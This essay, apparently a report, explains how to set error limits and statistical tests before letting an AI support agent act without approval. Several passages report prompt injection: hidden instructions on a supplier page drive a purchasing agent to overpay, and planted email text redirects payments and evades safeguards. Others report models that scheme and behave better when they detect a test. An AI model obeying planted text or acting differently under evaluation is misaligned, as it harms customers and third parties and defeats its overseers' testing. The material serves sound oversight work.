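Agent B has less than a third of agent A's error rate but causes thirteen times the loss. Weighting the classes differently does not fully solve the problem. Lonkar proves that under any weighted average of two or more components, one system can score better overall and still be worse on the component that matters most. Lonkar proposes giving each critical kind of error its own limit, so that good results elsewhere cannot compensate for exceeding it.

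The average error rate can also be misleading within a single class. Suppose 90% of refund requests are simple and the agent gets 0.5% of them wrong, while the other 10% are complicated and it gets 15% wrong. Overall, it gets 1.95% wrong, just under the limit, and letting it act alone costs 97.5 cents per refund, compared with $1 per refund for reviewing them all. If the manager splits the class, so that the agent pays the simple refunds alone and staff review the rest, the average cost falls to 32.5 cents.

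The complicated cases are worth a reviewer's time only if the reviewer can improve on the agent's decision. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026), the best policy is to seek help when its value exceeds a threshold. An agent may be very unsure whether a parcel arrived, but asking the employee adds little if the employee sees only the same tracking page, and the shop would do better to ask the courier.

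### Putting a price on an error

The loss from a wrong action rarely equals the amount shown on the screen. In the rule, L should be the average loss from wrong actions, which may be larger than the average refund. For deletions, a few cases may account for most of that average. If 99 of 100 wrong deletions cost $1,000 each in staff time and compensation, and the other destroys a wholesale customer's records and leads to a $1.9 million claim, the average loss is about $20,000. The manager could see dozens of wrong deletions, all of them $1,000 cases, and conclude that the average is $1,000.

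The acceptable error rate depends heavily on whether mistakes can be reversed. If the shop adopts the 30-day delay before erasure, and staff restore 95% of the wrongly deactivated accounts in that time at a cost of $20 each, the average loss per error drops from $20,000 to about $1,020. The highest error rate at which the agent could justifiably act alone then rises nearly 20-fold, from 0.005% to about 0.1%.

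Slow detection matters because an agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent authorized to place orders of up to 50,000 rupees each. A supplier's web page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival as unavailable, and the agent places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. If each order was at the limit, the overpayment comes to about 333,000 rupees. If the orders were also spread evenly over twenty working days, a daily check would have limited the overpayment to about 17,000 rupees.

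A small loss can add up when an error affects many people. If the agent wrongly treats 200 complaints about a delivery failure as duplicates, and each mistake loses $2, the total loss is $400. The manager should ask how many actions one misunderstanding could produce and, if they would all go wrong together, use the total loss rather than the loss from one action.

Some of the harm falls on people outside the company. In the purchasing example, the rival supplier loses sales, and if the goods are safety equipment, workers may be put at risk. None of them agreed to let the agent place orders. Their losses belong in L even though they will not appear in the company's accounts. Whether the company may impose such a risk at all depends on these people's rights as well as the size of their losses.

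Where dollar figures are too uncertain to be useful, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) offers a rougher method that sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they do if wrong. Software blocks the dangerous ones, approves the low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The method is workable, but it gives no error rate at which an action should move from one group to another.

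### If the price is wrong by a factor of ten

The manager's estimates of L will be rough, so she should check whether a large mistake in them would change her decision. The table gives the limits for a $1 review by a perfect reviewer.

| Action | Limit if the true loss is ten times lower | Limit as estimated | Limit if the true loss is ten times higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close a duplicate ticket | None; review never pays | 50% | 5% |
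| Pay a refund | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Delete an account | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.0005% |

Suppose the agent is wrong in 3% of its ticket closures, 0.11% of its refunds and 1 in 1,600 of its deletions. In every column, the agent should close tickets and pay refunds without approval, and a person should review deletions. Even a tenfold error in the manager's estimates would not change these decisions, so she doesn't need to refine them further.

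If 1% of refunds were wrong, the decision would depend on the estimate of L, the loss from a wrong refund. The agent should act alone if L is $50, but not if it is $500. Apart from false blocks, overestimating L wastes at most the price of a review on each refund, while the loss from underestimating it has no such cap. If L is really $500 and the agent acts alone, each refund carries an expected loss of $5, which is $4 more than a review costs. If L is really $5 and staff review every refund, the shop spends $1 per refund to avoid an expected loss of 5 cents, wasting 95 cents. A manager who is unsure should therefore use the higher estimate.

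The shop has to set the limits itself, because the AgentAbstain results give little reason to expect an agent to be more careful when more is at stake.

### When errors spread

The calculation so far treats each action separately. But a wrong action can lead to others, and fewer people will notice if the later steps also go unreviewed. Darapaneni and colleagues model this with a, the share of actions that nobody reviews. Let c be the cost of a review (r above), h the expected harm from one unreviewed action before it spreads (pL above), and β the strength of propagation. The expected cost per action is:

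T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The first term is the cost of reviewing the remaining actions. The second is the harm from unreviewed ones, which grows faster than a because errors have more unreviewed steps to pass through. To find the cheapest share, set the slope of T to zero, which gives −c + h + 2βha = 0. The solution is:

a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

If this comes out below 0, staff should review everything, and if it comes out above 1, they should review nothing.

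Darapaneni and colleagues work through three agents with β = 1.5. They put the best unreviewed share at 0.08 when h is 0.8 of the review cost, and at zero when h exceeds the review cost. Both results match the formula. When h is a third of the review cost, they give 0.78, but the formula gives 0.67. To get 0.78, h would have to be 0.3 of the review cost. They also write that full autonomy is not worthwhile when errors propagate, which is too strong. Under their own formula, reviewing nothing is cheapest once h falls below c / (1 + 2β), which is a quarter of the review cost when β is 1.5.

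For refunds, the model replaces the single 2% limit with a range. At an error rate of 2% or above, staff should review every refund, as before. Below 0.5%, they should review none. In between, they should review some. At 1%, for example, the agent should pay a third of refunds without review. The average cost is 92 cents per refund, compared with $1 for reviewing all of them and $1.25 for reviewing none. Under the simple rule, staff would review none at that error rate, which is the most expensive of the three choices.

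How much weight to give this depends on β, which Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge nobody has estimated. If β were 0.1, the agent could pay every refund without approval up to an error rate of about 1.7%, which is close to the limit under the simple rule. A mistaken refund probably causes few further errors, unless the customer explains on a forum how to get one. A wrongly closed complaint may cause more, because it can prevent a refund and a replacement that should have followed. The model also assumes that reviewers catch every error and that unreviewed cases are no easier than the rest. A manager who lets the agent handle the simple cases should do better than the model predicts.

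### Losses the shop could not survive

Expected cost is a sensible guide when the shop can absorb its losses and average them over many actions, but a poor one when a single loss could end the business. Suppose the agent's error rate for deletions is 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, which is just inside the limit. The shop deletes 2,000 accounts a year. Reviewing them would cost $2,000, and letting the agent act alone has an expected cost of $1,600. Under the rule, the agent should act alone, for an expected saving of $400 a year.

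But one wrong deletion in 100 leads to the $1.9 million claim, so each year the shop would have about a 1 in 1,250 chance of a loss that might bankrupt it. Many owners would reasonably pay $400 to avoid that, because a bankrupt shop has no later years in which to collect the savings.

One reply is to keep the rule but count ruin as worse than its dollar amount. If the manager weights the $1.9 million claim tenfold, the average loss becomes about $191,000 and the limit falls to roughly 0.0005%, so deletions need review again. This is consistent, but the weight is a judgment about how much risk the owners will bear and can't be derived from an error rate.

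*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a blunter rule, which sends an action to a person if the chance of success is too low, if the cost exceeds a spending limit, or if the action is irreversible, however confident the agent is. This protects the shop from a rare disaster that it left out of its estimates of p and L. But the guide counts sending emails and making purchases as irreversible, so a person on a support desk would have to approve every reply, and the volume of requests could make staff less careful when they review deletions. It seems better to require review only for actions that are both irreversible and potentially ruinous.

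Even mandatory review would reduce the yearly chance of the $1.9 million claim only from 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 2,500 if the reviewer missed half the errors. The 30-day waiting period would reduce it to about 1 in 25,000 without any review, if staff restored 95% of the wrongly deactivated accounts and were as likely to restore the wholesale customer's account as any other.

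## How many tests does it take to show that a rate is low enough?

The manager's limits (50% for closing tickets, 2% for refunds and 0.005% for deletions, with a perfect reviewer) apply to the agent's true error rate, which she can only estimate from tests. Suppose she tests 50 refunds and finds no errors. An agent that gets 4% of refunds wrong, twice the limit, would still get all 50 right about 13% of the time. If she relied on the observed rate of 0%, she could stop requiring approval for an agent that loses the shop money.

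She should instead compare the limit with the upper bound, which is the highest error rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence level. With few tests, the upper bound is far above the observed rate, but the gap shrinks as she adds tests.

### Tests without an error

Suppose the agent is wrong with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent. It gets one test right with probability 1 − p, and all n of them right with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

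(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 50 error-free tests, the bound is 5.8%, nearly three times the refund limit. To find how many tests a given limit requires, the manager sets p to the limit and solves for n, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Action | Limit | Tests needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
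| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close a duplicate ticket | 50% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Pay a refund | 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| Delete an account | 0.005% | about 60,000 | about 95,000 | about 126,000 |

For small rates, one error raises the bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and two errors raise it to 6.3/n. An agent that makes one error in 149 refund tests has an observed rate of 0.7%, but its upper bound is 3.1%, so it has not passed.

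The limits apply to proposed actions, so a "test" here means one refund that the agent proposes and somebody checks. Cases where it rightly proposes no refund do not count towards the 149. In the shop's ordinary traffic, the agent proposes a refund for 883 of every 1,000 requests, so the manager would need about 169 requests to get 149 tests. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble deployment traffic, which is doubtful for fixtures.

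The shop deletes 2,000 accounts a year, so the 60,000 tests for deletions would take 30 years of real deletions, all of them correct. If it adopts the 30-day delay before erasure, which raises the limit to about 0.1%, it would need about 3,050 tests. Published benchmarks are much too small to provide either number of tests. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 customer-service tasks, and an agent that broke no rules in them could still have a violation rate of up to 10.9%.

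The 95% means that an agent whose true error rate is above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that an agent that passed is 95% likely to be below the limit, because if a developer submits only agents that are above the limit, every agent that passes will be above it too.

Taken literally, the cost rule could be met with fewer than 149 refund tests, because expected cost depends on the manager's best estimate of the error rate, not on the worst plausible one. If she starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, her average estimate after n tests without an error is 1/(n + 2), which falls below 2% after 49 tests. But that answer depends on the starting assumption, and someone eager to launch the agent could choose a more optimistic one. The upper bound doesn't need a starting assumption. Checking the extra 100 tests would cost about $100, which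 seems worth spending to avoid an argument over the assumption. For deletions, the choice of method hardly matters, because even the more lenient calculation requires about 20,000 tests.

Good agents can also fail. The careful agent from earlier, with 1 wrong payment in 883, would get through 149 tests without an error about 84% of the time. An agent with a true error rate of 1%, half the limit, would do so only 22% of the time. If the manager expects an agent like that, she should plan a larger test that allows some errors. With 1,000 tests she can accept up to 12 errors, and the 1% agent would pass about four times in five. She has to choose the number of tests beforehand, because adding tests until the result looks good gives a bad agent several chances to pass. If she wants to add tests as she goes, she needs a different rule.

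### Why pooling the tests doesn't work

Suppose the agent completes 300 tests without an error, 100 for each of its three actions. The upper bound on the error rate for each action is then 3%, which is well below the limit for ticket closures, above the 2% limit for refunds, and far above the limit for deletions. Treating all 300 tests as one sample would lower the bound to 1%, but that bound doesn't apply to refunds alone, because only 100 of the tests involved refunds.

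The 1% bound is correct for the average error rate over an equal mix of the three actions, but if all the errors fell in one class, that class could have a 3% error rate. If the shop drew the 300 tests from its ordinary traffic, the sample would contain about 240 ticket closures, 60 refunds and most likely no deletions, and the upper bound for refunds would rise to 4.9%.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that if a class makes up a share s of all cases, an overall limit of α guarantees only that the class's own rate is below α/s. The paper studies the fields in an agent's tool calls, such as the recipient, amount and body of an email. In its tests, an attacker plants text in an email or web page to change one of these fields, for example to redirect a payment to another account. Fields that specify a target, such as a recipient or a payment account,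 made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% overall limit would allow attackers to change about 8% of target fields.

Their most extreme result comes from InjecAgent, a benchmark of such attacks. A safeguard with an overall limit of 10% let through every target field that had been attacked, but it seemed to do well because the many harmless fields kept its overall violation rate down to 2.9%.

When Rahman and colleagues set a separate limit for each type of field, the safeguard held violations in target fields to 0.3% or less in tests with a 1% limit. But it also reduced the number of tasks agents completed. In the main comparison, agents completed 35.1% of tasks without any defence, 25.2% when the safeguard restored the suspicious field to a trusted value, and 9.9% when it rejected every suspicious call. These figures come from replaying recorded runs, so the agents could not try another way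 to finish the task.

A separate limit doesn't help when a class is too rare to test. Rahman and colleagues had only about 91 fields containing credentials, such as passwords, across all six models. They would have needed about 300 to show a violation rate below 1%, and 91 were only enough to show a rate below about 3%. They pooled credentials with other high-risk fields and said that the guarantee covers the group, not credentials alone. The shop could also pool deletions with other irreversible actions, but it would then know little about deletions in particular.

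### Judging several classes at once

Testing each class separately creates a smaller problem, which is that the manager has more chances to pass a class wrongly. If she judges three classes at 95% confidence and all three are really above their limits, the chance that she passes at least one is up to 15%. To keep that chance to at most 5%, she can divide the 5% equally among the classes and test each at 98.3% confidence, which is called the Bonferroni correction. It works even if the results for different classes are related, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

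The correction adds relatively few tests. With m classes, each class needs ln(0.05/m) / ln(1 − p) error-free tests. For three classes, refunds need 203 tests instead of 149, and ticket closures need 6 instead of 5. Even with 20 classes, refunds would need only 297. If the manager knows that she can't run enough tests for deletions, she can leave them out and divide the 5% between the other two classes, so that refunds need only 183 tests. She must do this before seeing any results.

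She needs the correction if she wants to tell the owners that every class she has approved is under its limit. If each class is a separate decision with its own consequences, a 5% risk for each may be acceptable without the correction.

### Running 50 cases 20 times

Testers often run each fixture several times, as Rabanser and colleagues did. Suppose the manager runs 50 refund fixtures 20 times each and sees no errors in 1,000 runs. If all the runs were independent, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.3%, far below the refund limit. If the agent always did the same thing with the same fixture, the repeat runs would add no information, and she would have only 50 tests, with an upper bound of 5.8%.

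The truth is usually somewhere in between. Survey statisticians use a correction called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

Here k is the number of runs per fixture, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same fixture. ρ is 0 if errors in those runs are independent, and 1 if all runs of a fixture end the same way. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the approximate equivalent number of independent tests.

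| Correlation ρ | Design effect | 1,000 runs are worth | Upper bound with no errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 tests | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 345 tests | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 149 tests | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 95 tests | 3.1% |
| 1 | 20 | 50 tests | 5.8% |

Refunds therefore pass only if the correlation is no higher than about 0.3. More reruns may not help, because at a correlation of 0.5, 50 fixtures can never provide more evidence than 100 independent tests, however often the manager runs them.

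She can't estimate the correlation from 1,000 error-free runs, because she would need to see whether errors cluster in particular fixtures. She could estimate it from runs of an earlier version of the agent that made some mistakes. Without such evidence, she should count fixtures rather than runs.

Rerunning the same case helps a developer find and fix intermittent errors. If the agent wrongly refunds the 45-day-old headphones one time in five, the error has about a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs. But to establish an error rate, the manager would do better to run 1,000 different cases once each. An intermittent error would then appear in some of the cases where it could occur, on average at its true rate.

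The same problem arises whenever several observations share a cause. Fifty fixtures made by changing the customer's name in one template are closer to one test than to 50. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman and colleagues warn that when one agent run contains several fields of the same type, counting them all can make the upper bound too low. They suggest keeping one randomly chosen field per run, or counting the whole run as a failure if any of those fields fails. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), a method for agents that search for information and use tools, also takes the whole run as its unit. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which concerns when a robot should ask an expert for help, does the same because one uncertain movement can affect everything that follows.

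### Choosing how confident the agent must be

So far, the manager either lets the agent issue the whole class of refunds without review or keeps reviewing all of them. She could instead have the agent attach a confidence score to each proposed refund, let it issue those that score above a threshold, and send the rest to her staff. This resembles Chow's reject option, except that she has to find a safe threshold from data.

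Suppose she has 1,000 proposed refunds with confidence scores and known right answers, and 25 of the proposals are wrong. The numbers are invented.

| Lowest confidence at which the agent pays alone | Refunds it pays | Wrong payments | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 700 | 6 | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 850 | 13 | 1.5% | 2.4% |
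| No threshold | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% | 3.5% |

The 80% threshold has an observed error rate below 2%, but the upper bound on that rate is too high. The 90% threshold looks acceptable. However, the manager has tried several thresholds on the same data, and each one she tried increased the chance that at least one would look acceptable by luck.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to search among thresholds without losing the guarantee. Each candidate threshold's error rate is presumed to be too high unless the data are strong enough to reject that. With the Bonferroni correction, the manager would test each of the five thresholds at 99% confidence. The 90% threshold would then narrowly fail, and she would have to use the 95% threshold.

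The alternative is fixed-sequence testing. The manager chooses an order beforehand, here from the strictest threshold to the loosest, and tests each threshold at the full 95% confidence until one fails. In the example, 99%, 95% and 90% pass, 80% fails, and she stops. The agent pays 70% of refunds without approval, compared with 50% under the Bonferroni correction. No correction is needed because she makes an error only if she passes a threshold that is really too loose. She has at most a 5% chance of passing the first such threshold, and if it fails, she doesn't test any others.

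The procedure guarantees, with a probability the user chooses, that the true error rate at the selected threshold is below the limit. In one image-recognition experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues allowed a 10% chance of exceeding the limits and found that the procedure exceeded them about 10% of the time, so it was not needlessly strict.

#### A guarantee that holds on average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a simpler method with a weaker guarantee. For a yes-or-no error, the user chooses the loosest threshold for which

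(wrong actions above the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

where n is the number of proposed actions in the data. In the shop's example, the 80% threshold gives 14/1,001, or 1.4%, and passes. Removing the threshold gives 2.6% and fails. The agent would therefore pay 85% of refunds alone.

Conformal risk control is more permissive partly because its guarantee holds only on average, over all the sets of test cases the manager might have drawn. Some sets will give a threshold that is too loose, and she will probably draw only one and use the result for months. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of an agent that chooses between acting and various kinds of check, describes this guarantee as weaker than one that holds with high probability. If the tests produce no errors, 49 are enough to accept a 2% limit under conformal risk control, instead of 149.

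Second, the formula divides by all the proposed actions, including those the agent sends to a person. If the agent paid only 100 of the 1,000 refunds and got 19 of them wrong, the result would be 20/1,001, just under 2%, although 19% of its payments were wrong. The shop's limit applies to the refunds the agent actually pays, and conformal risk control in this form does not limit the error rate among those. *Learn then Test* can divide by only the paid refunds because it allows the error rate to go up and down as the threshold changes. Conformal risk control requires a loss that moves in only one direction, and its guarantee can fail badly if the loss does not. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces this requirement with a condition on how stable the procedure is.

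#### What happened when researchers used it with agents

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, used conformal risk control on agents that operate a phone. A separate model scores the risk of each proposed tap or swipe, and a calibrated threshold determines whether the action goes ahead. They write that a 1% limit ensures that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but their formula also counts blocked actions in the denominator. Staying under such a limit doesn't necessarily reduce harm. On 150 harmful tasks, CORA's harm rate was 4.37%, compared with 3.58% for a phone agent called AutoGLM running without it, although CORA handled far more of the tasks correctly (80% against 44%).

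Zhang and colleagues used a rule closer to *Learn then Test*, with 20 candidate thresholds and one action from each of 40,000 simulated runs. The true risk was under 0.5%, but they could not establish any limit below 1.4% because their formula adds a safety margin that shrinks only with the square root of the number of tests. Unlike the simpler binomial calculation, the formula can handle errors of varying severity, but it needs far more tests when outcomes are simply right or wrong. The shop would need 3,745 error-free refund tests instead of 149.

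A threshold is also only as useful as the confidence score it is applied to. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) asked a small language model to rate its confidence in 10,705 answers. It used only eight different values, which leaves few places to set a threshold. The usual cut-off of 0.5 accepted nearly every answer, and 82% of the accepted answers were correct, barely better than accepting them all. A classifier trained on the model's internal state did much better. At the same cut-off, 95% of the answers it accepted were correct, and it accepted 76% of all the correct ones. Nearly all the questions involved finding an answer in a given passage, so a support desk may get different results. Alves and Vermeersch also chose their thresholds without the kind of guarantee that *Learn then Test* provides.

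The guarantee can still hold when the score is poor, but the safe threshold becomes stricter, so the agent sends more cases to people. If the score is useless, the manager may find that no threshold passes.

#### When future cases differ from the test cases

*Learn then Test* assumes that the test cases and future cases are independent draws from the same source. Conformal risk control makes a slightly weaker assumption, that the cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. If someone shuffled the shop's test refunds together with next month's, nobody should be able to tell which were which better than by guessing.

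Ordinary events can break this assumption. The shop might change its returns policy, a supplier might ship a faulty batch, or customers might discover that a certain phrase gets their refunds paid. Rahman and colleagues tested the effect of a change in the type of attack. They set one threshold using attacks that left the attacker's text visible word for word, then tried it on attacks that did not. The average violation rate rose to 4.8%, against a limit of 2%, and the worst case was 60%. Setting new thresholds on the new attacks brought violations back under the limit, but when the score could hardly detect those attacks, the safeguard had to interfere with 84% of harmless fields.

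### The best of 20 versions

Developers rarely test only one version of an agent. They try different models, instructions and tools, and then report the version that did best. Suppose they test 20 versions on 100 refunds each, and every version has a true error rate of 5%. If the results are independent, there is a 92% chance that the best version shows an error rate of 2% or less. That low rate would be due to luck, even if the developers reported it accurately.

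The upper bound alone does not protect against this. If 20 versions all have an error rate of exactly 2%, each has about a 5% chance of getting through 149 tests without an error. The chance that at least one does is about 64%. When all the versions face the same fixtures, their results tend to be correlated and the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

One solution is to treat the versions like the candidate thresholds in *Learn then Test*. Under the Bonferroni correction, each of the 20 versions would need 297 error-free tests. The developers could then choose any version that passed, such as the fastest, because the guarantee covers all of them at once.

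Developers can usually get by with fewer tests if they choose the best version on one set of cases and test only that version on a fresh set. This takes 149 more error-free refund tests, with no correction for the number of versions they tried. A fresh set is also the only good solution when they have been reading the failures and rewriting the instructions to fix them. Nobody can then tell how many versions they have effectively tried, and the agent may handle the old cases well for reasons that don't apply to new ones. Once the developers have used the fresh set to make changes, they need another one for the next test.

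### Promote, reject or neither

Testing can also be inconclusive. If the agent makes no errors in 149 refund tests, the manager can conclude that its error rate is below 2%. If it makes seven or more, she can conclude, with the same confidence, that its rate is above 2%. If it makes one to six errors, she can't conclude either, and the agent's authority should stay as it is while she gathers more evidence.

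In *ParEvalLayer*, Huang and Shen (2026) apply a similar idea to comparisons between two agents. They ask whether someone who has run only part of a benchmark can already report that a new agent is better than an old one. Their method promotes the new agent if the evidence shows that it is better by a required amount, and rejects it if the evidence shows that it is not. If neither is clear, the method continues testing until the task budget runs out, then abstains.

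The method first checks that every group of tasks, such as each application or level of difficulty, has appeared often enough. It then takes the difference between the two agents' scores on each completed task and repeatedly draws random samples from these differences. It promotes the new agent only if the other agent does better in at most 5% of these samples, and it applies the same standard to rejection.

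Huang and Shen tested this on finished public benchmarks by hiding the later results. They called a fraction of the tasks sufficient if wrong promotions, wrong rejections and decisions with missing groups were each at most 5%, and at most 25% of comparisons remained unresolved.

| Benchmark | Share of tasks needed to show which agent is better | Share needed when the new agent must be 10 points better |
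| --- | --- | --- |
| AppWorld (using everyday apps) | 15% | 15% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 20% | 30% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 25% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (repairing software) | More than 95% | 35% |

The method more often failed to reach a decision than reached a wrong one. After a quarter of SWE-bench Verified, it had made few wrong decisions but had left 94% of comparisons unresolved. Reporting only its accuracy on the comparisons it decided would have made it look excellent. The tau-bench result is the closest to the shop's work, but it is based on only six pairs of agents.

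The order of the tasks mattered too. When Huang and Shen ran the cheapest tau-bench tasks first and forced a decision after a quarter of them, they spent only about 12% of the new agent's full cost. But they wrongly rejected it in four of the five comparisons where it was at least 5 points better. The manager would make the same mistake if she tested the simple refunds first and stopped when the results looked clear.

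She could use ParEvalLayer to decide whether a new model should replace the current one, but not whether either model should pay refunds without approval. A new model that is wrong in 4% of refunds is better than one that is wrong in 10%, and should be promoted in Huang and Shen's sense, but its error rate is still over the shop's 2% limit.

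## What can be concluded from prepared test cases alone?

The upper bounds calculated so far apply to real use only if the test cases come from the same source as the cases the agent will handle there. Prepared test cases don't, because someone invented the customers, simulated the tools and decided which answers were right.

Suppose the shop's developer has 200 prepared test cases for duplicate tickets. In 100 of them, a customer has written twice about the same problem, and the agent should close the second ticket. In the other 100, two tickets look alike but concern separate problems, and the agent should leave both open. The agent gets all 200 right. To justify telling the manager that the agent can safely close tickets without approval, the developer still needs several premises that the test results don't supply.

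### From 200 cases to acceptable harm

The table lists six claims the developer might make. Each goes further than the one above it and needs an additional premise.

| Claim | Additional premise | What could support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent handled these 200 cases correctly | The records of its actions are complete and the answer keys are right | The fixtures, plus a check of the records and keys |
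| It would do so again | Its behaviour varies little between runs, and nobody changes the model, instructions or tools | Repeated runs of the same version |
| It would do so on other cases made the same way | The 200 cases are a random sample of the cases that could have been made | Random draws from a defined generator |
| It would do so on real tickets | The generated cases resemble deployment traffic, and the agent acts the same way outside a test | A comparison with real cases |
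| It would do so when someone tries to mislead it | The tests include the tricks that people will try | Tests by people who are trying to fool it |
| The resulting harm would be acceptable | The remaining errors are rare and cheap enough for everyone they affect | Estimates of the losses, and a decision by someone responsible for them |

Prepared test cases alone support only the claim in the top row. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents that solve a task once often fail it on another run, so the developer has to rerun the cases before claiming that the agent would handle them correctly again. Even then, the result may go out of date. Shajari distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the present situation. In his example, a trading agent earned its authority under assumptions about market volatility. A severe disruption breaks those assumptions, although the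 agent, its tools and its login have not changed. The shop might face a similar problem during a courier strike, when hundreds of customers send nearly identical complaints, few of which are duplicates.

To draw conclusions about cases the agent has not seen, the developer needs a generator, a procedure that produces cases at random according to written rules. It might pick a problem from a list of 40, then a product, then the number of days between the two tickets. If he drew his 200 cases this way, the 100 look-alike cases among them give an upper bound of 3% on the agent's false-action rate across all the look-alike cases the generator could have produced. The calculation doesn't apply to cases he wrote by hand, because they are not a random sample.

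*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, so one model can be clearly better than another on the benchmark without being clearly better on the wider population.

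"Similar questions" still means questions similar to those in the benchmark. If the developer's generator produces only short tickets in good English, his 3% bound doesn't cover a customer who writes three angry paragraphs in Polish. External validity means that results under test conditions carry over to real ones. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate it, according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluation bodies. For a customer-facing application, the guidance recommends that tests approximate real use in format, style of interaction and difficulty.

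Random sampling doesn't help against people who try to mislead the agent, because they don't choose their cases at random. Suppose that 1 in 100 ways of wording a false refund claim would work. Tests with random wordings would show a 1% error rate, but a fraudster who tries 100 wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works and can then use it every time. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of the reliability measures in their study. Even testers who include attacks can get very different results for the same safeguard.

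Whether the remaining harm is acceptable depends on the losses from each kind of error and on who bears them, and no test of the agent can measure either. Rabanser and colleagues warn that people could use good reliability scores to justify deploying an agent too early if they treat the scores as sufficient when they are only necessary.

### One failure against 200 passes

A single failure can establish more than 200 passes can. If the agent closes a complaint about a missing parcel as a duplicate of one about a damaged parcel, the developer knows that it can make this mistake, even if the test case isn't typical. To claim that the agent rarely makes it, he needs test cases in roughly the proportions found in real use.

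*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar asymmetry that arises if a model behaves differently in tests and in use. Test results can still show that the model is able to do something, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does it, and a rate that is below some limit in tests can be above it in use. In the paper's worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, against a limit of 10%. If the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in deployment is 25%.

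Averaging more runs would not reveal whether a model behaves differently in test-like settings than elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. One always behaves well in test-like settings and never elsewhere, while the other behaves well half the time everywhere. Both average 50% over an even mix of test-like and other settings.

The manager can therefore act on a failure at once, but how far she should narrow the agent's authority depends on the action. Suppose she has been letting the agent delete accounts without approval, and in a fixture it deletes the account of a customer who only wanted to leave the newsletter. She should immediately restore approval for all deletions. At 2,000 deletions a year and $1 per review, this would cost about $5.50 a day, while one wrong deletion costs $20,000 on average. If the agent had instead refunded the headphones delivered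 45 days ago, restoring approval for every refund would cost $883 a day. The failure would prove that the fault exists, but not that it affects all refunds, so it would make more sense to restore approval only for refunds on orders delivered more than 30 days ago, which might be 20 a day.

A pass still has some value. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept a test result as an upper limit on a model's misbehaviour in deployment if the test conditions make that misbehaviour more likely. The developer could argue that his look-alike tickets are harder to tell apart than real ones, because both tickets in each pair come from the same customer on the same day. But he would need evidence that they are harder for the agent. On one set of science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between how hard the question writers thought a question was and how hard it was for 22 language models.

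### When the failure is artificial

The main objection to acting on a failure in a prepared test case is that the test case itself may be at fault. The answer key may be wrong, or a simulated tool may have returned nonsense. The model may also have noticed that it was in a simulation and concluded that nothing it did would matter, a possibility raised in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

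Artificial failures are rare in some test suites and make up most of the failures in others. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), one coding agent plants a bug in a program and writes a hidden test for it, and another agent tries to repair the program. The researchers inspected 50 repairs that had passed every other test but failed the hidden one. The bug remained in 45, three were legitimate repairs that the hidden test wrongly rejected, and two were unclear. An estimated 6% of these failures were therefore artificial (95% interval 2% to 16%).

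*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) reports the opposite result. One version of the system agreed with the answer key in 41 of 48 cases. In the other seven, the facts given in the test case contradicted the expected answer. For example, one case was labelled "hazardous" because its actions were supposedly in the wrong order, but the order given was correct. After the researchers made the facts and answers consistent, the system agreed in all 48 cases, so all seven apparent failures had come from errors in the test cases.

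The asymmetry therefore holds only for valid fixtures, so the developer has to check each failure, which is still much easier than showing that 200 passes represent real use. He can ask a colleague to work through the case without seeing the answer key, confirm that the simulated tools returned what the real ones would, and rerun the test. The manager can restore the approval requirement for an expensive action before he finishes, since she will have wasted only a few reviews if the failure turns out to be artificial.

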